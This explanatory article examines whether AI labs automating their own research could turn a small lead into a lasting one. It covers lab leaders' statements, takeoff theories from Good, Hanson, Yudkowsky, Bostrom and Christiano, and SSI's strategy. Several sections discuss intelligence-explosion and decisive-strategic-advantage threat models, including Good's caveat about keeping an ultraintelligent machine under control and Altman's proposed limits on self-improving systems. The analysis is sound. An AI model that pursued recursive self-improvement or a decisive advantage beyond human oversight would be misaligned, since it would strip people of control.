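# Lab leaders' claims that automating AI research makes an AGI lead self-reinforcing

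## What it means for a lead in AI to reinforce itself

The heads of several leading AI companies have said or implied that the first company to automate AI research could turn a small lead over its rivals into a lasting one. The argument is that a company whose AI can do AI research improves its AI faster, the improved AI then does the research better, and competitors who began a few months behind fall further behind. Such a lead is self-reinforcing, meaning that the larger it is, the faster it grows.

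The statements discussed here come from four people. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he gave up day-to-day control to become the lab's chair and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, heads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a small company that had no revenue as of July 2026, according to 智东西's Chinese report *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning they train models at or near the best level yet reached. SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders cannot tell how it compares. The four differ in how firmly they make the claim, and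 some of Sutskever's statements count against it.

### Five premises

The claim holds only if each of these does:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Their work makes AI progress faster.
3. Most of the extra speed goes to the lab that owns the systems.
4. Rivals cannot copy or buy the same thing soon enough.
5. The lead lasts long enough to matter.

Someone who thinks each of the five steps is 80% likely, given the steps before it, must conclude that all five have only about a 33% chance of holding, so it matters which steps a speaker has endorsed.

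Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and judging the experiments that improve AI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 account of the company's own work, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing what to pursue. The most extreme form of automated AI research is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Favaro and Clark call RSI "not inevitable". In August 2026 Axios wrote that the industry had not fully achieved it, since people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing.

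Favaro and Clark think more research would speed up progress even if Claude never learns to pick good problems. They argue that breakthrough ideas come years apart, and that most of the work in between is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. A researcher who only sets the direction can then steer far more work than before. Amdahl's law limits this gain, since speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. Anthropic has already hit this limit, as Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

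None of this puts one lab ahead of another if they all speed up together. Hyperdimensional's February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes all the major American frontier labs automating large parts of their research at once, with effective workforces growing from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Companies outside the frontier labs can also use AI to improve AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left an AI agent called autoresearch to work overnight on improving a model with company data. It ran 37 experiments and, by Lütke's account, improved the model's performance by 19%. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they leave. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several top researchers to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate machine-learning research.

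Copying was quick in at least one well-known case. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei judged that R1 essentially replicated o1. He thought this was possible because the method was new and a little money still bought large gains, and he expected fewer companies to keep up as everyone spent more. Copying could therefore have been easy in 2025 and still become too slow to close a lead later, but that is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

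Many statements that sound like the full claim cover only its first two premises. Hassabis told reporters in May 2026 that "all the leading labs" were focused on self-improvement and that there would be "clear gains" in the speed of research, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He described what he saw so far as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive. He was talking about the whole field speeding up and did not say whether one lab would leave the others behind. Four months earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he had said that it "remains to be seen" how the loop can close without a human in it, according to a transcript in the newsletter A Letter a Day. Amodei, also at Davos, spoke of a loop in which models "good at coding and good at AI research" help produce the next generation. That passage, which SmarterX quoted on its company blog,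 is also about pace. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cited a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts agreed that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but an expert can agree with that and still expect it to happen at several companies at once.

Sutskever seems to expect something similar. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the most likely outcome was several very powerful AIs "created roughly at the same time", and he complained that self-improving AI was the "one big idea that everyone has been locked into". Amodei has come much closer to stating the full chain. In his January 2025 essay he wrote that, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he was referring to America's lead over China.

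### Takeoff

Much of the argument depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A fast takeoff, also called a "hard takeoff", an "intelligence explosion" or, informally, "FOOM", lasts days to months. A slow one lasts years. According to the blog introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), belief in a fast takeoff is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists. Ramez Naam, the futurist who wrote the essay, doubts that a fast takeoff will happen.

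How much a small lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. A follower three months behind misses very little of a ten-year takeoff, but would only be starting a three-month takeoff when the leader finished it. Takeoff refers to what AI systems can do, though, not to their effects on the rest of the world. Axios pointed out that even a rapid explosion inside the labs could take far longer to change daily life, because companies would have to redesign their work and governments would have to build expertise.

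### Lag, gap and power

People who say a lab is ahead may mean different things. One is the time lag, which is how many months a follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Another is the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's on the same day. A third is the commercial or military power that the capability gap gives the leader.

If capability doubles at a steady pace, the gap equals 2 to the power of (lag ÷ doubling time). One measure of capability is the length of the tasks that a model can complete on its own, in hours of skilled human work. Anthropic puts the doubling time for this measure at roughly four months, down from an earlier seven. At that pace, a three-month lag means a gap of 2 to the power of ¾, or about 1.7 times. When the leader's model can complete 12-hour tasks, the follower's can complete tasks of about seven hours.

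If the doubling time shortens to one month for both labs, the same three-month lag becomes a gap of 2 to the power of 3, or 8 times, and the follower's model manages only an hour and a half against the leader's 12 hours. In Anthropic's figures, that is the gap between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are a year apart. Although the gap has widened, the follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader.

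Whether such a lead reinforces itself depends on whether and when the follower speeds up too. If the leader moves from four-month to one-month doublings today, the follower might do the same in three months, or never.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap if the follower speeds up 3 months later | Lag in that case | Gap if the follower never speeds up | Lag in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
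| 0 | 1.7 times | 3 months | 1.7 times | 3 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 3 months | 8 times | 12 months |
| 6 | 8 times | 3 months | 38 times | 21 months |
| 12 | 8 times | 3 months | about 860 times | 39 months |

For the first three months the gap is the same in both cases. An observer who watched it jump from 1.7 to 8 could not tell a passing advantage from a runaway one, and would learn the lag only by waiting for the follower to catch up. For a lead to reinforce itself, something like the right-hand columns has to happen: the follower has to miss the speed-up, or reach each stage of it later and later. A shrinking lag can also mislead, because it can make the race seem to be closing when the gap hasn't changed. With one-month doublings, a follower who stayed within a factor of 1.7 would be only about three weeks behind.

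In January 2025, Amodei estimated how far DeepSeek was behind both in time and on the scaling curve, the relation between what a company spends on training and how good the model is. He said DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, performed close to American models seven to ten months older. He also put it behind the American frontier by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, and thought that figure generous to DeepSeek. The two estimates roughly agree, because he guessed that better methods cut the cost of a given quality of model about fourfold a year, and at that rate seven to ten months come to a factor of between 2.2 and 3.2.

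Power does not follow automatically from either number. Amodei describes a scenario where the United States and China have equally good AI, but China still takes a commanding lead because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base. A lab could also be well ahead in capability and earn nothing from it, as SSI would if it succeeded and kept the result to itself.

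### A firm's lead and a country's lead

Amodei's argument about a durable advantage was about countries. He expected several American companies to have the millions of chips he thought the next stage required, and asked whether China would have them too. If it did not, he wrote, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies holding what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems smarter than top human experts in most fields, running in many copies. The American lead would then stand even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overtook each other every few months, hired each other's staff and copied each other's methods.

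A country's lead depends heavily on hardware. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (February 2025) observed that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance between generations, and warned that the American lead would last only with vigilant enforcement of export controls. Those controls don't give one American lab an advantage over another, because both can buy the same chips. A firm's lead over its American rivals has to rest on ideas, staff, money and unreleased models, and most of these can move between firms.

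Evidence about a national lead therefore can't safely be applied to a company's lead, or the reverse. Someone who thinks an American lead could last may not believe the same of his own company's. The national framing is also disputed. A writer at 404 Media objected that Amodei was presenting an ultimatum in which the world ends up under either American-owned AI or Chinese-owned AI.

### How to read a leader's statement

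Whether a lab leader's statement counts for or against the claim depends heavily on its wording. Before deciding, it helps to know exactly what he said, how firmly he said it, to whom, and what he stood to gain.

Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause in AI development, and that they expected Anthropic to join one if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) made their position sound much less conditional when it wrote in June that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development".

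Even a single speaker can make these claims more or less firmly at different times. In June 2025 Altman called OpenAI's use of AI in its research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and Fortune (2025) reported his caveat that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code autonomously. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Neither remark gives a date or a test. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave both when he put the chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Events can prove him wrong about automation, but his forecast doesn't cover who would benefit from it.

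Amodei qualified his sentence about a durable advantage with "at least the possibility", and he was writing to persuade Americans to keep strict controls on chip exports to China, where some of his competitors are. He denied that the controls were a way to avoid competition. Anthropic published its later account of self-improvement while the company, worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests don't show insincerity. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account.

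The same discount applies to doubters, because a lab that starts behind has an interest in saying that leads do not compound. When Sutskever predicted that several powerful AIs would appear at about the same time, he was also explaining why SSI, which had raised $3 billion, could compete with far richer companies. He said that those companies used much of their computing power to serve customers, and that SSI could show its approach worked without computing at the largest scale. Eight months later Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI planned to have ten times as much computing power within a year.

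## 1965 to early 2024: from theories of takeoff to the labs' first claims

The idea of machines that improve themselves is much older than the companies now trying to build them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1959. Good's best-known version dates from 1965, and *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth reproduces it. The argument takes only a few sentences:

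1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

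According to a book extract on the reading site Bookmate, Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth is much less secure, because a machine can design a better successor without starting an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. The total improvement never exceeds about 21%. If every generation is instead 10% better than the last, capability doubles about every seven generations and keeps growing. Good gives no reason in the passage to expect constant gains rather than shrinking ones, and he doesn't say how long a generation takes. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

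Good wrote about "the first" ultraintelligent machine but did not discuss a second one. Serious debate about whether the first machine's owner would stay ahead of everyone else began only much later.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on whether one project could pull ahead

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the main improvements to itself, use each round of better tools to build the next, and stay closed until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would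 take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

He thought the closest real attempt was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It had a head start of many years on what turned out to be the right technology. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

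Hanson doubted it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. He argued that most tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. A closed team lacks that community. Hanson counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

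He also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap is wider when competitors have very different resources, when winning once helps a firm win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower when firms buy inputs from each other, share standards, or can see what the others are doing. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced smaller gaps than the origin of life had, mainly because information had come to leak more easily, and he expected such leaks to help limit the gap in future too.

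Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

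Like UberTool, a frontier lab uses its own tools to speed up its engineers. But UberTool was supposed to keep its best tools to itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models, including to people building competing AI. The Engelbart example is also weaker evidence for Hanson's conclusion than it looks. Engelbart's tools could not do research by themselves, so the thousands of small insights had to come from people, and he employed few of them. A company with many thousands of AI agents might produce those insights internally. Favaro and Clark describe most research at Anthropic as scaling something up and fixing what breaks, which fits Hanson's view of where progress comes from but makes his conclusion less certain.

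### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the winner's position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages that are enough for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) makes the definition more specific by requiring that the leader have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. A company can have the best model, the most customers and a year's start and still fall far short of either definition.

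Bostrom ties the advantage to takeoff speed in two stages. He first treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort going into an AI system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists further improvement. Once the AI supplies much of the design effort, optimisation power grows as the AI gets better. Improvement then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises quickly enough to prevent it, because the easy improvements have already been made. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, reconstructs the rest of the argument as a chain in which low recalcitrance leads to an intelligence explosion, which leads to a decisive advantage and then to control of humanity's future. It objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable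 way, which makes a claim about its rate of increase hard to test.

Bostrom then compares the length of the takeoff with the distance between competitors. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it together without any of them ever getting far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. A takeoff of months to a few years could produce either outcome. Bostrom found that the runner-up in past races for important technologies was typically a few months to a few years behind, so a takeoff of weeks would be shorter than most of those gaps.

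Two later papers question whether superintelligence would lead to domination. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) points out that the first superintelligence may not be unstoppable, since AIs only slightly less intelligent might be able to resist it. Unless takeoff is short enough, rivals also have time for their own breakthroughs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) imagines AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that some rung would let a project dominate everyone on the rung below. The paper finds it plausible that no such rung exists, even though very advanced AI would give a decisive advantage over competitors who had only today's systems. In that case, a leader would need to be several rungs ahead and stay there while foreign governments tried to steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

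If that argument is right, domination is harder but still possible. If AI advanced one step every week, a three-month lead would be about thirteen steps. The objection is therefore strongest against people who expect the steps to be both small and slow.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual progress in February 2018. His *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even this "slow" takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

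His main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. That earlier system would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The incredibly intelligent AI would then arrive in a world full of very strong AI. Its owner would gain the difference between the best system and the next best, which is much less than the difference between the best system and none.

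Slow takeoff in this sense also means that AI has large effects sooner. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky worked through a passage of the essay under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano argues there that the two sides disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligence exists. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will already have had a big impact by then.

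Human evolution is the usual counterexample. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built cities, so perhaps a small change in design can produce an enormous jump in ability. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. AI developers are deliberately looking for useful abilities, and should find the easy improvements early and one at a time. That seems a good reason to expect fewer jumps, but it doesn't rule one out. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

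A slow takeoff would give the leader's rivals time to respond, copy and bargain. According to Astral Codex Ten, the outcome would probably depend on the usual political and economic competition, with no single place from which anyone could control it, although a few governments and the largest corporations might matter more than everyone else.

But even in a gradual takeoff the margin grows, because the same time lag becomes a bigger gap in output as growth speeds up. An economy six months ahead is about 9% larger when output doubles every four years, and about 41% larger when it doubles every year. Christiano's definition also allows the acceleration to happen inside a large firm, which is roughly what the labs now say they are doing.

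### How the idea reached OpenAI's founders

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman published two blog posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. He was then president of Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. *Machine intelligence, part 1* recommends Bostrom's "excellent book" and uses the comparison with chimpanzees. Altman wrote there that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", because self-improving software would add its own exponential growth to that of human programmers and computing power. In the same sentence he said it might instead be so gradual that people would barely notice.

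Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, followed in the first week of March, as Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) shows. He called for governments to regulate SMI because what happened with the first one "will be very important". He suggested that self-improving software should need human intervention before each new iteration, and that the first SMI should have to detect any others under development but "take no action beyond detection". The second rule would stop the first system from using its head start against another, so Altman must have thought it might do that. He wasn't optimistic that such safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei.

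Two months later Altman tried to start his own project. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes his emails to Elon Musk, who became a co-founder of OpenAI and its main early funder. In May 2015 Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed building general AI for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Many of the archive's emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. The emails are candid, but both sides in the lawsuit influenced which ones became public.

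At first the founders' answer to a dangerous leader was to have many AIs of similar strength. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, suggested in a draft reply to *Wired* that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Ilya Sutskever had already seen a problem with this in January, when Musk forwarded him a message criticising OpenAI's plan to share its research. Sutskever replied that if a hard takeoff occurred, and unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". His reason was safety, but secrecy would also close off one of the main ways for followers to catch up, whether or not he intended this.

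By 2017, Sutskever's emails described hardware as the way to win. In June, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. In July, he told Musk and Brockman that within as little as four years an overnight experiment might use so much computing that, given the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He listed "an overwhelming hardware advantage" among OpenAI's needs, to be secured through a deal for new chips. He noted that Google had used computing power to improve a model's design, work that "usually requires lots of researcher time", but he did not present automated research as a way to pull ahead.

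The same correspondence shows that a lead in ideas was hard to keep. Eight days after that memo, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run an obstacle course. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, warned Musk that any published advance "can be almost immediately re-implemented and incorporated". On his account, Google could then run it at a scale that OpenAI couldn't afford, so publishing mostly helped OpenAI's richest competitor.

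### "AGI dictatorship" and the Charter

The founders' fear of a single winner shows most clearly in their dispute over who would run OpenAI. In 2017 they were planning a for-profit company, and both Altman and Musk wanted to be chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. On 20 September Sutskever emailed both men on behalf of himself and Brockman (the full text is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever said that he and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, and argued that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

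Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. OpenAI has since said that he walked away when he did not get majority equity and full control. Other court documents show how much the founders thought about Hassabis. According to one, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed him down.

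The email is good evidence that Sutskever and Brockman took the danger seriously, since Sutskever was not trying to impress the public or sell anything. But it is poor evidence about how a lead would grow, because he assumed that whoever controlled AGI would have enormous power and did not explain why a second AGI would not appear a few months later. He was also in the middle of a negotiation, and warning of dictatorship was a way to argue for giving Musk less control.

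In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". The OpenAI Charter, published that April, promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter also said that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less, as Sutskever had suggested in 2016.

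OpenAI would judge for itself which projects were aligned with its values and how likely they were to succeed. The promise also doesn't depend on leads being self-reinforcing, because the danger described in the Charter is that two labs finishing close together might both skimp on safety. If anything, the two-year trigger implies that rivals could still catch up at a late stage, since the promise would be unnecessary if the leader had already won.

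### Two documents from 2023

In February 2023, Altman set out OpenAI's plans in the essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond". He described the first AGI as just a point along a continuum of intelligence. He warned that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that even if the transition began slowly, its final stages would probably be fast. He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and wanted AGI efforts to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments.

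Altman preferred that AGI come soon and then take off slowly, partly to avoid a compute overhang, in which a large stock of chips already exists when someone discovers how to use them for much better AI. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more chips there may be, and the faster the discovery could spread across them. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case for this view and finds it stronger than expected. The weak point is that the companies hurrying towards AGI also pay for much of the growth in chips, so hurrying may not reduce the overhang at all.

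The essay contains the first half of the argument for a self-reinforcing lead, that AI improves AI and progress speeds up, but very little of the second half. Altman mentioned the harm that an autocratic regime could do with "a decisive superintelligence lead", which is close to Bostrom's phrase, but he didn't predict that the first company to reach AGI would get one. His request for coordination makes sense only if several efforts are so close that the leader's restraint wouldn't be enough.

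Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, made the clearest early prediction of a lasting lead. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck that Anthropic had prepared for investors as part of a plan to raise as much as $5 billion. In it, the company wrote that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that companies training "the best 2025/26 models" would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

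The passages that TechCrunch published give no explicit reason for this. The surrounding text is mostly about scale: a model ten times more capable than the best then available, a billion dollars spent over 18 months, and clusters with tens of thousands of chips. Scale could sustain a lead even if no AI did research. The winners would earn money by automating other people's work and spend it on the next training run. A newcomer would have to raise billions of dollars for a competing model, knowing that the incumbents could cut their prices or release something better the day it launched.

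Anthropic also called its planned model a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which sounds like self-improvement. TechCrunch connected the phrase to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This replaces some of the people who would otherwise rate the answers, but the model does not choose experiments or design its successor. In the published passages, Anthropic did not present the method as the cause of the lead. Someone at Anthropic may well have had recursive self-improvement in mind, since automating much of the economy could include automating AI research, but the quoted words better fit a lead that comes from scale.

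They also came from a company asking for money. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that venture capitalists tend to exaggerate how good their projects are, and that he would be highly sceptical of an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would probably not talk that way. That may be too harsh on Anthropic, which needed investors to train a frontier model and had to tell them why early money mattered. But late investors are afraid of hearing "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", so the sentence would have been useful to Anthropic whether or not it was right.

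In July 2026 Anthropic's models still ranked top on most independent benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), but several labs were racing to build frontier AI, so no company yet had a lead that the others couldn't close. The forecast could still come true in a weaker form, with a few companies together leaving newcomers behind but none holding a lasting lead over the others.

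## Safe Superintelligence since June 2024: a research-only company

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted with its board to dismiss Altman. In June he announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, as Fortune (2024) reported. About a year earlier, Anthropic had told investors that newcomers would soon be unable to catch up.

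On its website, Safe Superintelligence calls itself "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab, with one goal and one product". The product is a safe superintelligence, so the company would sell nothing weaker before then. The founders promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and said their business model would insulate the work from "short-term commercial pressures". They call the lab the first of its type, but do not predict in the statement that the company will reach superintelligence before its competitors, or that whoever gets there first will stay ahead.

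### What SSI gives up, and for what

A lab that sells nothing has no revenue to spend on chips, so it can grow only as fast as investors fund it. In September 2024 Gross, then SSI's chief executive, said the company would probably have no product for a few years, according to a Verge note, *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival*. The Information described the offer as one for investors comfortable with "the total absence of any business plan".

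SSI also gets no feedback from users. Dwarkesh Patel raised this in his November 2025 interview with Sutskever, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. Patel pointed out that aircraft and the Linux operating system became much safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He didn't see why superintelligence would be different.

In return, SSI's researchers don't have to build product features or meet release dates. Sutskever said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs.

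For its research-only strategy to work, SSI needs an idea that the larger labs lack and can't replace by buying more chips. If leads in AI are strongly self-reinforcing, SSI also has to finish first, because a safer system would be worth very little once the leader was out of reach. Otherwise, SSI could finish second or fourth and still matter.

### Money, chips and staff

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Reported investors |
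|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
| March or April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks and others |
| July 2026 | about $5 billion | undisclosed | Nvidia |

The figures for these rounds come from 智东西 and FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), and total about $8 billion. Nvidia did not disclose its investment, so the $5 billion figure comes from press reports. 智东西 also cites the data company PitchBook, which put SSI's total at $7 billion before the Nvidia deal. That is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's statement in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion, unless SSI quietly raised another $4 billion in the following eight months.

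FutureSearch puts the company's staff at roughly 50, although 智东西 found only 33 on LinkedIn. With 50 employees, the 2025 valuation is $640 million per employee.

SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until the Nvidia deal, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The planned tenfold increase in its computing power is to come from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. Dina notes that OpenAI is deploying the same generation of hardware, so SSI's chips won't be better than its rivals'. SSI hasn't disclosed how much computing power it started with. FutureSearch's median forecast is that it will have 0.25 gigawatts in 2028. Thinking Machines, another start-up founded by former OpenAI employees, has an agreement with Nvidia for at least one gigawatt.

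The company has lost one founder. In 2025 Meta offered to buy SSI and Sutskever refused, but Gross left for Meta in June. Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy president. Patel suggested that a founder would be unlikely to leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Gross had gained "a lot of near-term liquidity" and was the only person from SSI to join Meta. Gross's departure is mildly bad news for SSI, because he knew the research far better than any outsider and still preferred to go. It would have been much worse if several researchers had gone with him.

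By 25 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product or paper. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one of its investors, Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, had said in August that SSI's first model was coming within days. FutureSearch now gives SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, down from 38% in August, and a 40% chance of showing nothing through 2028. Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. If so, SSI is less insulated from commercial pressure than its founders intended.

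### Back to an "age of research"

Sutskever told Patel that AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In the second, companies mostly scaled up one recipe, pre-training, in which a model learns from as much data as possible. Companies saw this as a low-risk investment because more chips and data reliably gave a better model. But Sutskever said the data would run out, and he doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. So he thought the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

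Sutskever thinks today's models lack the ability to generalise. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and probably has the better career. People are more like the second student, and Sutskever said he had ideas about why. He wouldn't explain them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

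If he is right, automated research will help most with problems that labs can turn into training exercises, and least with finding the kind of idea SSI wants. That would fit Anthropic's report that Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. It would also weaken the argument for a self-reinforcing lead, since a lab could do research much faster and still miss the idea it needs.

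He has not stated the prediction very precisely. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He later clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Rapid progress would count against the first version but not the second. Neither version includes a test for whether a model has what is missing.

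### How much compute an idea needs

In his 2017 emails, Sutskever treated hardware as the way to win. By 2025 he thought computers had become large enough that it was "far from obvious" that research needed the largest ones. As evidence, he noted that AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the deep-learning boom, used two graphics chips. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips of 2017 in any single experiment. He equated those 64 with about two current chips.

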